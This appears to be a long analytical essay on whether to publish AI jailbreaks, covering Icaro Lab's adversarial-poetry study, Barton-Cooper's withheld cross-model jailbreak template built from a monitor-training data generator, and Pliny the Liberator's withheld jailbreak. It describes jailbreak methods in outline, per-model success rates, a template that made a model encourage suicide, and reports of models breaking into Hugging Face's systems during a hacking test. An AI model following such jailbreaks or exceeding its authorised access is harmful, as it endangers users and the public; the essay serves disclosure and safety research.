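In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) describe two tests. For the first, they wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each asking for something a model should refuse. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and six were about cyberattacks. Three were about manipulating people and three about loss of control, such as helping an AI system copy itself. The researchers sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine developers, with no follow-up messages. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of the poems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

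The second test used 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard MLCommons benchmark. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, converted them into verse, using five of the handwritten poems as style examples. The 25 models gave unsafe answers to 8% of the original prompts and 43% of the converted ones.

The table shows the results by developer. The last column averages the published scores of each developer's models.

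| Developer | Standard prompts in prose | Same prompts in verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |

The jailbreak is universal in the sense that it worked for many kinds of harmful request, but it did not work on every model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to prompts converted to verse than to the prose originals. The paper's claim that verse raised success rates "up to 18 times" fits only Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which had rarely given unsafe answers to the prose versions. Across all the models, the rate rose about fivefold.

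The second test is better evidence than the first because it has a baseline. The paper's tables include no score for plain-prose versions of the first test's 20 handwritten requests, so a reader can't tell how much of the 62% is due to the poetry.

### AI models as judges

The second test alone produced about 60,000 answers, too many for people to read. Three open-weight models labelled each answer safe or unsafe by majority vote, and people settled the unclear cases. Five annotators also labelled 600 of the answers as a check. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between the annotators and the models but give no figure.

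The judges counted an answer as unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or merely went along with a harmful request, so the 62% does not measure how many answers would have helped somebody build a weapon. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems.

Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges tend to mistake harmless replies for harmful ones. They still call their success rates a probable lower bound because they told the judges to be conservative. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check without the replies, which the group also did not publish.

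### What the group released and why

The paper states the idea in its title and gives success rates for every model and each of the 20 subjects. It prints six harmless lines about a baker and a cake instead of a real jailbreak.

The researchers told WIRED that the real poems were too dangerous to share, and that making such prompts is "probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). Federico Pierucci, a co-author, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the researchers had written the poems themselves, without a specialist.

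How easy the jailbreak is makes an awkward reason for Icaro Lab to withhold its poems, because the easier it is to write a working poem, the less it matters that the group kept its own. The argument makes more sense for people who would paste a finished poem into a chatbot out of malice or curiosity but wouldn't bother to write one. An easy jailbreak has many potential users of that kind.

The group followed the same policy in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), a follow-up on other kinds of storytelling. The paper withholds the prompts and the models' answers and describes the method only in outline, which the group thought was enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the set-up.

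The scores for named models may have helped attackers more directly than the idea did, since they show which chatbot to try first. MLCommons had held back similar results on one especially sensitive subject. But publishing the scores was probably right, because customers and regulators need to know which models are weak, and a developer has more reason to fix a bad score if it is public.

### Only Anthropic replied

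Farrant (2025) reports in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that the researchers contacted all the companies before publication to warn them and provide the full dataset. By the beginning of December, only Anthropic had responded, saying it was reviewing the study. The researchers' paper doesn't mention these warnings, even in the version revised in January 2026. The group seems never to have said publicly when it sent them, so it is unclear how much notice the companies had.

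Bertuzzi (2025) also had little success contacting the developers for *AI models’ safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds*. On 20 November, the day the study came out, six gave no immediate response and the other three were unreachable.

There is no sign that the group agreed an embargo with anyone. If such poems are as easy to write as the researchers believed, announcing the idea was a bigger risk than printing 20 examples of it, and delaying the announcement by a few weeks might have protected more people than keeping the poems secret. But a delay helps only if developers use it, and by the beginning of December only one of the nine developers had replied to the group. The flaw is also hard to fix. A filter that refused all verse would block legitimate requests for help with poetry, and it would not protect open-weight models already in circulation.

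Developers may also decide to leave a known weakness alone. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a different loophole that was still open weeks after a security firm reported it to Anthropic. Closing it might have stopped some attackers but could also have stopped companies from testing their own defences. Icaro Lab might still be waiting if it had promised to wait until every developer had fixed the problem.

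### What the secrecy protected

Withholding the poems probably did most to protect the models that were hardest to jailbreak. The handwritten poems succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's models and 30% against Anthropic's, compared with 9% and 5% for the converted prompts. The conversion also used secret poems as examples, so someone who knew only the general idea might have had even less success. The comparison is rough because the two sets covered different subjects, but it suggests that the group's own poems were more useful to an attacker than the idea alone.

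Knowing the idea, without the unpublished poems, may be nearly enough to jailbreak DeepSeek's, Mistral's and Google's models. Prompts converted into verse succeeded against them about two-thirds of the time or more, and an attacker needs only one success. A determined attacker can also avoid needing a jailbreak by stripping the safety training out of an open-weight model, which The Irish Times reports has become easy.

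Withholding the poems therefore mainly hindered abusers who wanted one of 20 specific kinds of help from a well-protected chatbot and wouldn't spend an evening writing their own. An evening of writing is a much smaller obstacle than the four days of programming that the makers of I-XRAY left to anyone who wanted to copy their glasses. Withholding the poems from the public was still reasonable, even if it prevented very little, because most readers had no use for them and some were written to get information about weapons.

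### The cost to other researchers

Other researchers had a use for the poems. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagreed with the decision to withhold them. In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, a post from the week after publication, he wrote, "They should release their data."

He didn't elaborate, but there are good reasons for his view. Without the poems, outside researchers can't check whether each one asks for the same thing as the prose request it replaces, or run them on a new model to see whether its developer has fixed the weakness. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), an outside follow-up, can only say that the poems match known dangerous requests "according to the authors".

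According to Bertuzzi, the researchers also argued from their results that leading companies' safety features fell short of what the EU's AI Act requires of general-purpose models. Other people should be able to examine the evidence for such an accusation, especially when the group's parent company is in the business of evaluating AI safety. One reader of Schneier's post repeated an accusation that the paper was marketing, similar to what critics had said of OpenAI and GPT-2.

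The group could have published the rate at which people agreed with the AI judges, the prose scores for its 20 requests and the dates it wrote to the developers. None of this would help an attacker, and it would have resolved several obvious doubts. Anyone who withholds hazardous examples should publish all the related information that is safe to share, because readers have to take the rest on trust.

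The poems had to be handled more carefully. A university group could have rerun them on the same models and published only the scores, or the European Commission could have asked to see them in private. Either would have tested Icaro Lab's main claim without giving the public a working prompt.

It is unclear whether independent researchers have replicated the study. The clearest repeat is Icaro Lab's own *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), which tested another open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on the standard prompts. The model gave unsafe answers to 47% of the prompts in verse and 10% in prose, close to the original averages.

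They also tried a smaller set of 20 poems, each paired with a prose version, in the same four areas as the original handwritten poems. Human labellers judged the model's answers unsafe for seven of the poems and six of the prose versions. Twenty pairs on one model can't overturn a result from 1,200 prompts and 25 models, but they show why the first study needed a prose baseline for its handwritten poems. If plain versions of such requests succeed nearly a third of the time on some models, poetry accounts for less of the 62% than it appears to.

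### Headlines about forbidden verse

In an early report, Bertuzzi described the method and the success rates and asked whether the companies were complying with EU rules. Within weeks, the technology site Futurism, which had already covered the study, ran a second article focused on the secrecy of the poems, Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*. The headline emphasized the danger, but the article also quotes Matteo Prandi, another of the study's authors, as saying that the poems were something "that almost everybody can do", which would mean that withholding them kept little secret.

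WIRED told readers that they could get ChatGPT to help them build a nuclear bomb by asking in verse, and that the method had worked to some degree on all 25 chatbots. In the study, however, GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model in the test, gave unsafe answers to only two of the 20 poems, and GPT-5 nano gave none. Readers could find these scores in the paper, but they couldn't see how much help the unsafe answers gave, and this secrecy made it easy to imagine the worst.

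The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also listed the study, in an entry titled *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025). Nobody seems to have measured how much of the attention came from the secrecy. A finding about poetry and nuclear weapons would have attracted reporters anyway, though Futurism would have had little reason to publish its second article if the poems had been public.

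This was an unusually direct attention hazard. Every story about the secret poems had to mention that they were poems, which was most of what an amateur needed to start experimenting, whereas a news story about secret molecules doesn't teach its readers any chemistry. Icaro Lab might have attracted less of this coverage by saying only that developers and qualified researchers could ask for the prompts. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the lab instead planned a public poetry challenge, inviting people to write the kind of verse it was withholding. Such a contest could help developers if they received the entries privately, but it would also encourage more people to try the technique.

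### Looser rules in 2026

The group loosened its policy within six months. In a May 2026 paper on Qwen3-14B, Sorokoletova and colleagues printed the instructions they had used to convert requests into verse, along with some sample prompts. They said they were not releasing a ready-made set of attacks and had included sensitive details only where necessary for the analysis. The Irish Times printed a line of the group's verse that month.

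Publishing this material in May was probably less risky than in November, because the idea had been in the news for half a year by then. But the group didn't explain what had changed. If it had said at the start that it would review the decision after six months, or once developers had replied, outsiders could have judged whether the new policy followed from the old one.

It is also unclear whether any developer has fixed the weakness. In April, Icaro Lab's *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of 31 models, most of them newer than those in the original study. The models gave unsafe answers to about 4% of plain harmful prompts and about 55% of the same prompts rewritten in five other literary and scholarly styles. Anthropic's models again did best, at 17%. None of the five styles was poetry, so a developer could have fixed the weakness to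 poems and still done badly. But the result suggests that most developers had not solved the broader problem of recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar language.

An Anthropic spokeswoman, speaking to the New York Times about safeguards in general, said that Claude has several layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." Bisconti and colleagues had conceded in their original paper that the extra filters a company may add around a model could stop some of the answers they counted as unsafe. They had tested the models with default settings and had not examined those filters.

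## A safety tool that turned out to contain a jailbreak (2025–2026)

Rich Barton-Cooper found a jailbreak by accident in a tool he had built for safety research, whereas Icaro Lab had set out to find jailbreaks. He was working at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and had planned to give the code away. Once he saw what the tool could do, he kept the code private and tried to warn developers. About a year later, he published his test results but not the jailbreak.

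### An afternoon's test

In August 2025 Barton-Cooper was working on monitors, AI models that watch other AI systems and flag signs that one is secretly pursuing goals its users didn't give it. Developing a monitor takes many examples of such behaviour, and real ones are scarce, so he wrote a program that used language models to generate artificial ones.

On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt that his program sent to the models. That afternoon he pasted it into an ordinary chat window and started changing it. Within two or three hours he had a version that worked reliably on one model. About three days later he had confirmed that the same version worked on three of the four leading models of the time. It was a template, so anyone who had it could insert a harmful request and expect a detailed answer.

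He had made each design choice to get usable training data, not to defeat anyone's safeguards, but together the choices happened to make a strong jailbreak. Someone reading the code for obvious dangers could easily have missed this, because the prompt was a research tool and looked like one.

He dropped the plan to release the code. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, the paper on the original project, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) also treat the generated examples as dual-use and share them only with safety researchers who need them. Keeping such tools private deprives other researchers of something useful. The UK AI Security Institute has since built similar generators and used them to test leading models before launch. It had the resources to build its own, but a student might have depended on the free copy.

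### What the template could do

Barton-Cooper later tested a refined version on 23 models from seven developers. His 179 requests, all for help with weapons or cyberattacks, came from a set of unambiguously harmful questions that Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues introduced in *ClearHarm* (2025). He sent each request both on its own and inside the template. He tested most models twice, once with their reasoning (the working a model writes out before it answers) turned down or off, and once with it turned up.

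Against the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded on 84% to 100% of the requests. It never succeeded against Anthropic's three newer models, and its one success against Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was probably a grading error. Each of the other 19 models gave at least one answer that counted as a full success. None of the 23 models tested came from OpenAI.

The table compares an older and a newer model from six of the developers, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The seventh, Z.ai, had one model in the test, which complied with 13% of the requests.

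| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Claude Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 99% | Muse Spark 1.1: 1% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5: 99% | Kimi K3: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 96% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 34% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 Fast: 17% | Grok 4.5: 0% |
| DeepSeek | V3.2: 98% | V4 Pro: 99% |

Most developers had improved considerably, partly by adding filters around the model. Barton-Cooper estimated the filters' effect by counting empty replies. Muse Spark 1.1 gave empty replies to 114 of the 179 templated requests with reasoning off, and to all 179 with reasoning on. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model without such filters, answered almost every request. This estimate is rough because a filter could also send a refusal that looks like the model's own.

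Turning on reasoning also usually made the jailbreak less effective. Its success rate fell from 99% to 24% against Kimi K2.5 and from 20% to zero against Kimi K3, whose written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of cases. But against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose slightly, from 92% to 99%.

A model can score zero and still answer some harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the plain requests, nearly always on the grounds that the information was public, but none of the same requests when they were put inside the template. Maple and colleagues also found three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This may be because a model can learn to recognise what a jailbreak looks like and refuse it whatever it contains.

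### How dangerous the answers were

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers, and Barton-Cooper counted only perfect scores as successes. This was stricter than Icaro Lab's method. He also reported the success rate for the plain requests, the baseline missing from Icaro Lab's test of its handwritten poems.

The grade still measures how specific and convincing an answer is, not whether the instructions would work. In one excerpt Barton-Cooper published, the test question asked about developing a dangerous pathogen, and the answer described adapting a type of virus that isn't known to cause disease and that gene therapists use to carry genes into the brain. The answer got a perfect score. Barton-Cooper estimated that the grader had misjudged about 1% of the successes, but he checked for refusals mixed in with the answers, so he could not catch an answer that was wrong or harmless.

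The best evidence that the danger was real comes from a biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, who reviewed some of the biology answers from Google's and SpaceXAI's models. The biologist found that the technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but that the models gave extensive, actionable detail on especially dangerous subjects. Barton-Cooper doesn't report a similar review of the chemical, nuclear or cyber answers. He notes that one answer about a chemical weapon ran to more than 17,000 words, but its length doesn't show that it was accurate.

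Barton-Cooper also found that the template could be used to cause harm without a malicious user. He changed it so that a model would give subtly harmful replies to innocent questions, then posed as someone who had just lost their job. Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged suicide over several messages. Someone running a chatbot service could hide such a template from users, who would see only a friendly assistant. He tested this informally and not on the full set of models, but it means a leak could also hurt unsuspecting users.

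### A year of trying to report it

Barton-Cooper began approaching developers in September 2025, using informal channels where he couldn't find official ones. A cross-model jailbreak is especially awkward to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that the reward schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic impose NDAs that don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company about the same flaw. A researcher who joined one scheme might have to choose between obeying its NDA and warning other developers.

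In October he emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI), the maker of Grok, at the address the company gave for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the sensitive parts blacked out. He received only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI may still have read Barton-Cooper's email. Grok 4 had been one of the easiest models to jailbreak in autumn 2025, but when he tested it again later, the template worked on only 11% of requests. Grok models' visible reasoning now often mentioned biological risk just before a refusal. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) reported a similar change in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI. They found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better on the other subjects they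 tested. SpaceXAI had evidently worked on Grok's defences in biology, but Barton-Cooper can't tell whether his email had anything to do with it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because a written acknowledgement could help someone sue them later. Silence makes an embargo hard to manage because the researcher can't tell whether the company is working on a fix. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing new models that had it. The experience led the two researchers to call for better reporting channels and an independent clearinghouse.

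He doesn't mention giving any company a deadline. He could have told each company in September that he would publish a redacted account after, say, ninety days, a normal embargo length that would have given an unresponsive company a reason to answer. Setting a deadline for publishing the template itself would have been reckless, because a company's failure to reply doesn't make the template any safer to publish.

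### What he published and what he kept

The public version, released in 2026, gives the success rates for each model and subject, names the broad kinds of technique involved, and prints short extracts from the harmful answers with the instructions removed. It leaves out the template and the explanation of how the template's parts fit together. Barton-Cooper had also removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. He reports that one made no difference and another was essential for several models, but he identifies the components only by number.

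A fuller private version may be available to affected developers and AI safety institutes. They apply through a form that asks for a name, an organisation and an intended use. Barton-Cooper has to vet the applicants himself, and he can't control what they do with the document. University researchers aren't among the intended readers, though they would be well placed to repeat his tests and have less at stake in the result than a developer.

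He gave several reasons for publishing even this much. The first was that the jailbreak contained no new techniques, because other researchers had already documented every part of it. This is true, but it doesn't show that publishing was safe, since his main finding was that models which may resist the parts separately can fail when someone combines them. A list of the parts still helps someone who is trying to work out the combination. Timm and colleagues catalogued 67 basic techniques and calculated that they could form more than 100 million different attacks, so knowing which few to start with saves a lot of searching.

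That saving matters less against the weakest models, where an attacker hardly needs a hint. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that each worked on more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one subject. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the combinations worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a vague hint probably wouldn't be enough for those models. Barton-Cooper's list is most useful for attacking models between these extremes.

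He worried that a reader might be able to rebuild the template from what he had written. He could have tested this by giving the draft to a trusted jailbreaker who had never seen the prompt and asking them to spend a day trying. If they had succeeded, he would have known to cut more.

His second reason was that the results would help defenders and inform the public. The affected developers could have received the same figures privately, so this reason depends mostly on the benefit to the public. As with Icaro Lab's scores, customers gain from knowing which models are weak. The results also show that good protection is possible, which makes it harder for a company to say that nothing can be done.

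Barton-Cooper recognised that naming weak models could also point attackers towards them. Timm and colleagues likewise warn that terrorists whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. The danger is plausible, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking. But an attacker can compare chatbots by trying them, which costs little and takes an afternoon, while a hospital won't run 179 weapons questions through each one before signing a contract. The published comparison therefore helps buyers such as hospitals more than it helps attackers.

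By then, FAR.AI had also published its own ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) named the two weakest of four leading models and estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for one and $278 for the other, compared with more than $14,000 for the two strongest. Barton-Cooper cited this as a precedent for his level of detail. A precedent reduces the extra harm from a second list and shows that another careful group made the same judgement, but it doesn't show that the first group was right.

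Publishing the breakdown by subject is harder to justify than publishing the overall scores. An attacker could use it to choose which model to ask about which kind of weapon, whereas most customers only need to know whether a model is weak. Barton-Cooper had a reason to include some of it, because he thought policymakers should know that cyber requests succeeded 47% of the time across all his tests, compared with 37% for the other subjects. He could have published those averages and sent the breakdown for each model to its developer. MLCommons did much the same with its most sensitive results.

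Reading only one of the two rankings can also mislead people. Grok was the weakest of the four models that FAR.AI tested, but Barton-Cooper's template got almost nothing from Grok 4.5. The single answer that counted as a success began with a refusal and broke off midway. Someone who saw only the template results might conclude that Grok was now one of the safest models. A developer can block a particular jailbreak without fixing the broader weakness, so a good score against one withheld prompt is little evidence of how a model will handle the next jailbreak.

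His remaining reasons were that he had withheld the template and had tried to warn developers first. Withholding it was clearly right, because a ready-made template that works across developers is the part an unskilled person could use immediately, and publishing it would have added little to the public's understanding. The attempts to warn developers made it fair to publish the results, because every company where he could find a contact had been given a chance to act.

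### How much time withholding could buy

Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, soon published a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that relied on a related idea. Barton-Cooper says that he and Pliny found it independently and that he found it slightly earlier.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) is dated 11 December 2025, three months after Barton-Cooper's chat session. Pliny is unlikely to have published a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 much before then. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review written soon after the launch, mentions that a Pliny jailbreak was already out, though it may not be the one Barton-Cooper meant. Silence therefore delayed public disclosure of the general idea by perhaps three months, or somewhat longer if Barton-Cooper meant a later jailbreak.

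Even three months may overstate how long rediscovery took, because it is the gap between one person's discovery and another's publication, and Pliny may have had the idea well before using it on GPT-5.2. Other people may have found it and told nobody. A single case can't give a reliable rate of rediscovery, but it does suggest that a researcher who finds a jailbreak in an afternoon should expect others to find it within months.

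The exact template may stay valuable longer than the idea. It worked on many developers' models without adjustment, while a prompt that works on GPT-5.2 might not work on other developers' models. Running Pliny's published prompt through the same 179 requests on the same models would show how much protection Barton-Cooper's secrecy still provides. If the public prompt did as well, withholding the private one would no longer achieve much.

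How long the secrecy delays attackers also depends on their skill. Davies reports that the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed between ten minutes and seven hours to jailbreak a model, depending on the model and the subject. The template would save people that skilled a day's work at most, but someone who has never written a jailbreak might not manage it at all without it. FAR.AI's estimate of $58 doesn't contradict this, because it is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software for generating and testing combinations, and FAR.AI deliberately withheld some of its attacks.

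Barton-Cooper could rerun the template every few months on the leading models that companies host, and release more detail once it no longer works on any of them. No fixed date will make the template safe to publish. Developers can fix or retire the models they run themselves, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but copies of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models will stay vulnerable for as long as people keep them. Those copies are a weak reason for permanent secrecy, because users can remove their safety training anyway.

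### Testing research tools before release

Barton-Cooper advises other safety researchers to look for ways their tools could be misused before publishing them. If a tool exists to make models behave badly under controlled conditions, he suggests asking how many changes would turn it into a working jailbreak. He would apply this to data generators, the prompts researchers use to attack models in tests, and the software that runs those tests.

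This is good advice, mainly because the test takes so little time. His took an afternoon, and he ran it only because he happened to think of it. If he had thought of it after the release, other people would already have had the prompt, and he, like DeepNude's maker, would have been asking strangers not to share their copies. A team could make the test routine, ideally giving it to someone who didn't build the tool and isn't looking forward to its release.

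However, the test also creates a hazard. Barton-Cooper's prompt was only a possible danger until he spent three hours turning it into a real one, which he then had to store and keep secret. A tester can limit this hazard by trying requests that models refuse but that would be harmless if answered, and by stopping at the first clear success, which is enough to postpone a release. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals stopped early for much the same reason.

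Barton-Cooper went much further, refining the template over several days and later measuring what each part contributed. He had some justification, because he couldn't have known which companies to warn without trying their models. The measurements are harder to justify. They may help a developer decide what to fix first, but anyone who obtains the private version could also use them to improve the template.

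A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because the tester may lack skill or may try only a well-protected model when the tool would work easily on a weaker one. If Barton-Cooper had tested only the one leading model that resisted his prompt in September 2025, he might have published the code believing it was safe. Testing several developers' models, including an open-weight one, is a sensible minimum.

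If the test reveals a problem, the researcher can withhold only part of the project. Storf and colleagues published their methods and findings about monitors but reserved the generated examples for people who needed them. This is harder for researchers who write their code in public from the first day, because other people may have copied the dangerous part long before anyone tests it.

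## A habitual publisher who held one back: Pliny the Liberator (2026)

Pliny the Liberator, who published a jailbreak idea close to the one Barton-Cooper kept private, rarely holds anything back. But on 24 July 2026 he announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it "for now". He doubted that publishing it would add any danger, but feared that it would lead to more bans on AI models. He invited experts to contact him.

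Pliny is a pseudonym, and he had his voice altered for his first major podcast interview. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), he has been jailbreaking leading models since 2023. In May 2023 he started a Discord community where people pool their methods, which had about 40,000 members by December 2025. He also keeps a public collection of jailbreak prompts on GitHub.

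### Why he publishes

Pliny gave his reasons on the Latent Space podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), where he appeared with John V, a colleague in the hacker group BT6. He said that jailbreaking was about "freedom of information, freedom of speech". He expects people's minds and AI models to become closely linked, so that limits on the models also limit their users. In *elder-plinius*, Downes (2025) took a similar question from another interview with Pliny about whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI.

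Pliny also thinks that treating guardrails as safety is a waste of time, because an experienced attacker who meets a refusal will "very quickly just switch models". He would rather fix the system around a model than train the model to refuse more. One such fix would stop an AI agent from leaking someone's credit card number. He argues that the companies depend on outsiders because they have too few researchers to explore their models alone, and he thinks those outsiders deserve at least to see the results of their work.

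This last belief led to a quarrel with Anthropic in 2025, when the company invited the public to try to break new safeguards in an eight-stage challenge. By his account, Pliny passed about four stages by adapting one of his old prompts. A bug then let him reach the end by resubmitting an earlier answer. Anthropic fixed the bug, announced that nobody had won yet and invited people to keep trying. Pliny would have had to start again, and he asked whether the company would publish the attempts it was collecting from volunteers. "I'm not gonna participate in this unless you open source the data," he recalls telling Anthropic. The company added a reward of $20,000 or $30,000 (he wasn't sure which) but kept the data private, so he stopped taking part.

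Pliny was objecting to private data, while John V objected to NDAs. John V said that leading companies ask BT6 to test their products under contracts that forbid it to "kiss and tell", and lose interest when the group asks to publish the data. But he admitted that the group sometimes gives way to get access to new technology, and is "open source up until we can't be". Pliny also made exceptions, telling the podcast that a dataset could come out "on delay" and that it was fine to keep one from a direct enemy. His decision in July 2026 was therefore less of a break with his principles than people might expect from his reputation.

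### Fable 5 is launched and withdrawn

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work and offered Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and pass risky ones to a weaker model.

Pliny soon announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said were the model's internal instructions. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of the company's safety systems. The spokesperson said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest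 contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic added that Pliny had persuaded the model not to refuse, a familiar weakness of language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses.

Both accounts could be true. Pliny counts getting past any guardrail as a success, while Anthropic counts only bypassing the core safeguards and getting meaningful help with something dangerous. Anthropic's test is the better measure of danger, but the company applied it to its own product, and outsiders couldn't check which model had produced which answer. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days, but he didn't say who.

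On Friday 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, which raised the fear of Russian or Chinese military intelligence using the models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

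The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. In return, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, Anthropic agreed to report people who misuse its models, to involve officials in planning later launches and to look for weaknesses in its own security.

### The finding behind the order

Anthropic's statements point to a different finding as the cause of the shutdown, but people connected it to Pliny's post because the post came only days before the order. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* (2026), by 0DIN, a company that deals in jailbreaks, calls his viral jailbreak the "proximate cause" of the shutdown.

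Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was relying on a report about one narrow technique, which had led the model to find a few minor, already known software flaws. By the end of the month, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with officials, Anthropic was more definite. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

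Anthropic had an interest in making the finding look trivial, but much less reason to name the wrong researchers, especially when Amazon was helping to review the report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, also thought it described ordinary defensive work. In an article that Willison (2026) discusses in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic gave her the report, though she said the company wasn't paying her.

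Pliny's post may still have made officials more nervous, but neither of Anthropic's statements mentions it. The best available evidence is that the order resulted from a report by another company's researchers, not from Pliny's well-publicised claim. This matters for Pliny's later decision because it suggests that withholding a jailbreak from the public does not protect a model from a ban.

### What he was afraid of

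The next big launch gave Pliny some reason to think that publishing a jailbreak would not lead to a ban. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, after a preview limited to partners vetted by the US government. It did so even though, according to its safety documentation, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research policy from disclose.io, pointed out that this was arguably a worse result than Amazon's.

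The government clearly had no simple rule that a jailbreak leads to a ban. In June an anonymous source told the news site Axios that Fable 5's return might depend on an "attitude fix" at Anthropic, a remark quoted by Willison (2026) in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. If bans depend partly on how well a company gets on with officials, a researcher can't predict what a new jailbreak will lead to. That makes Pliny's caution understandable, but it is hard to know whether it could prevent anything.

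On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Two days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their models, with heavy fines for defying an order to do so. A court-ordered deadline to delete published research on an iPhone flaw fell on the same day, according to *Policy Pulse*. Pliny made his announcement on 24 July. He may not have had these events in mind, but they made it a bad time to publish anything that looked dangerous.

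### Restraint without a belief in danger

Pliny withheld his jailbreak because he was worried about how officials would react, whereas most of the others who withheld their work were worried that somebody would misuse it. The jailbreak could still count as an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because publishing it could lead to a bad government decision. But his announcement isn't evidence that the technique was dangerous. He doubted that it was, or at least that publishing it would make matters worse, so it is a misreading to cite him as a radical who finally found something too hazardous to share.

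Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 mainly because he wanted researchers to respect a company's caution, not because he thought the model was dangerous. Danger wasn't Pliny's main reason either. He wanted to avoid giving a government a reason to take a model away, since a ban is worse than any guardrail for someone who wants ordinary people to have less restricted AI.

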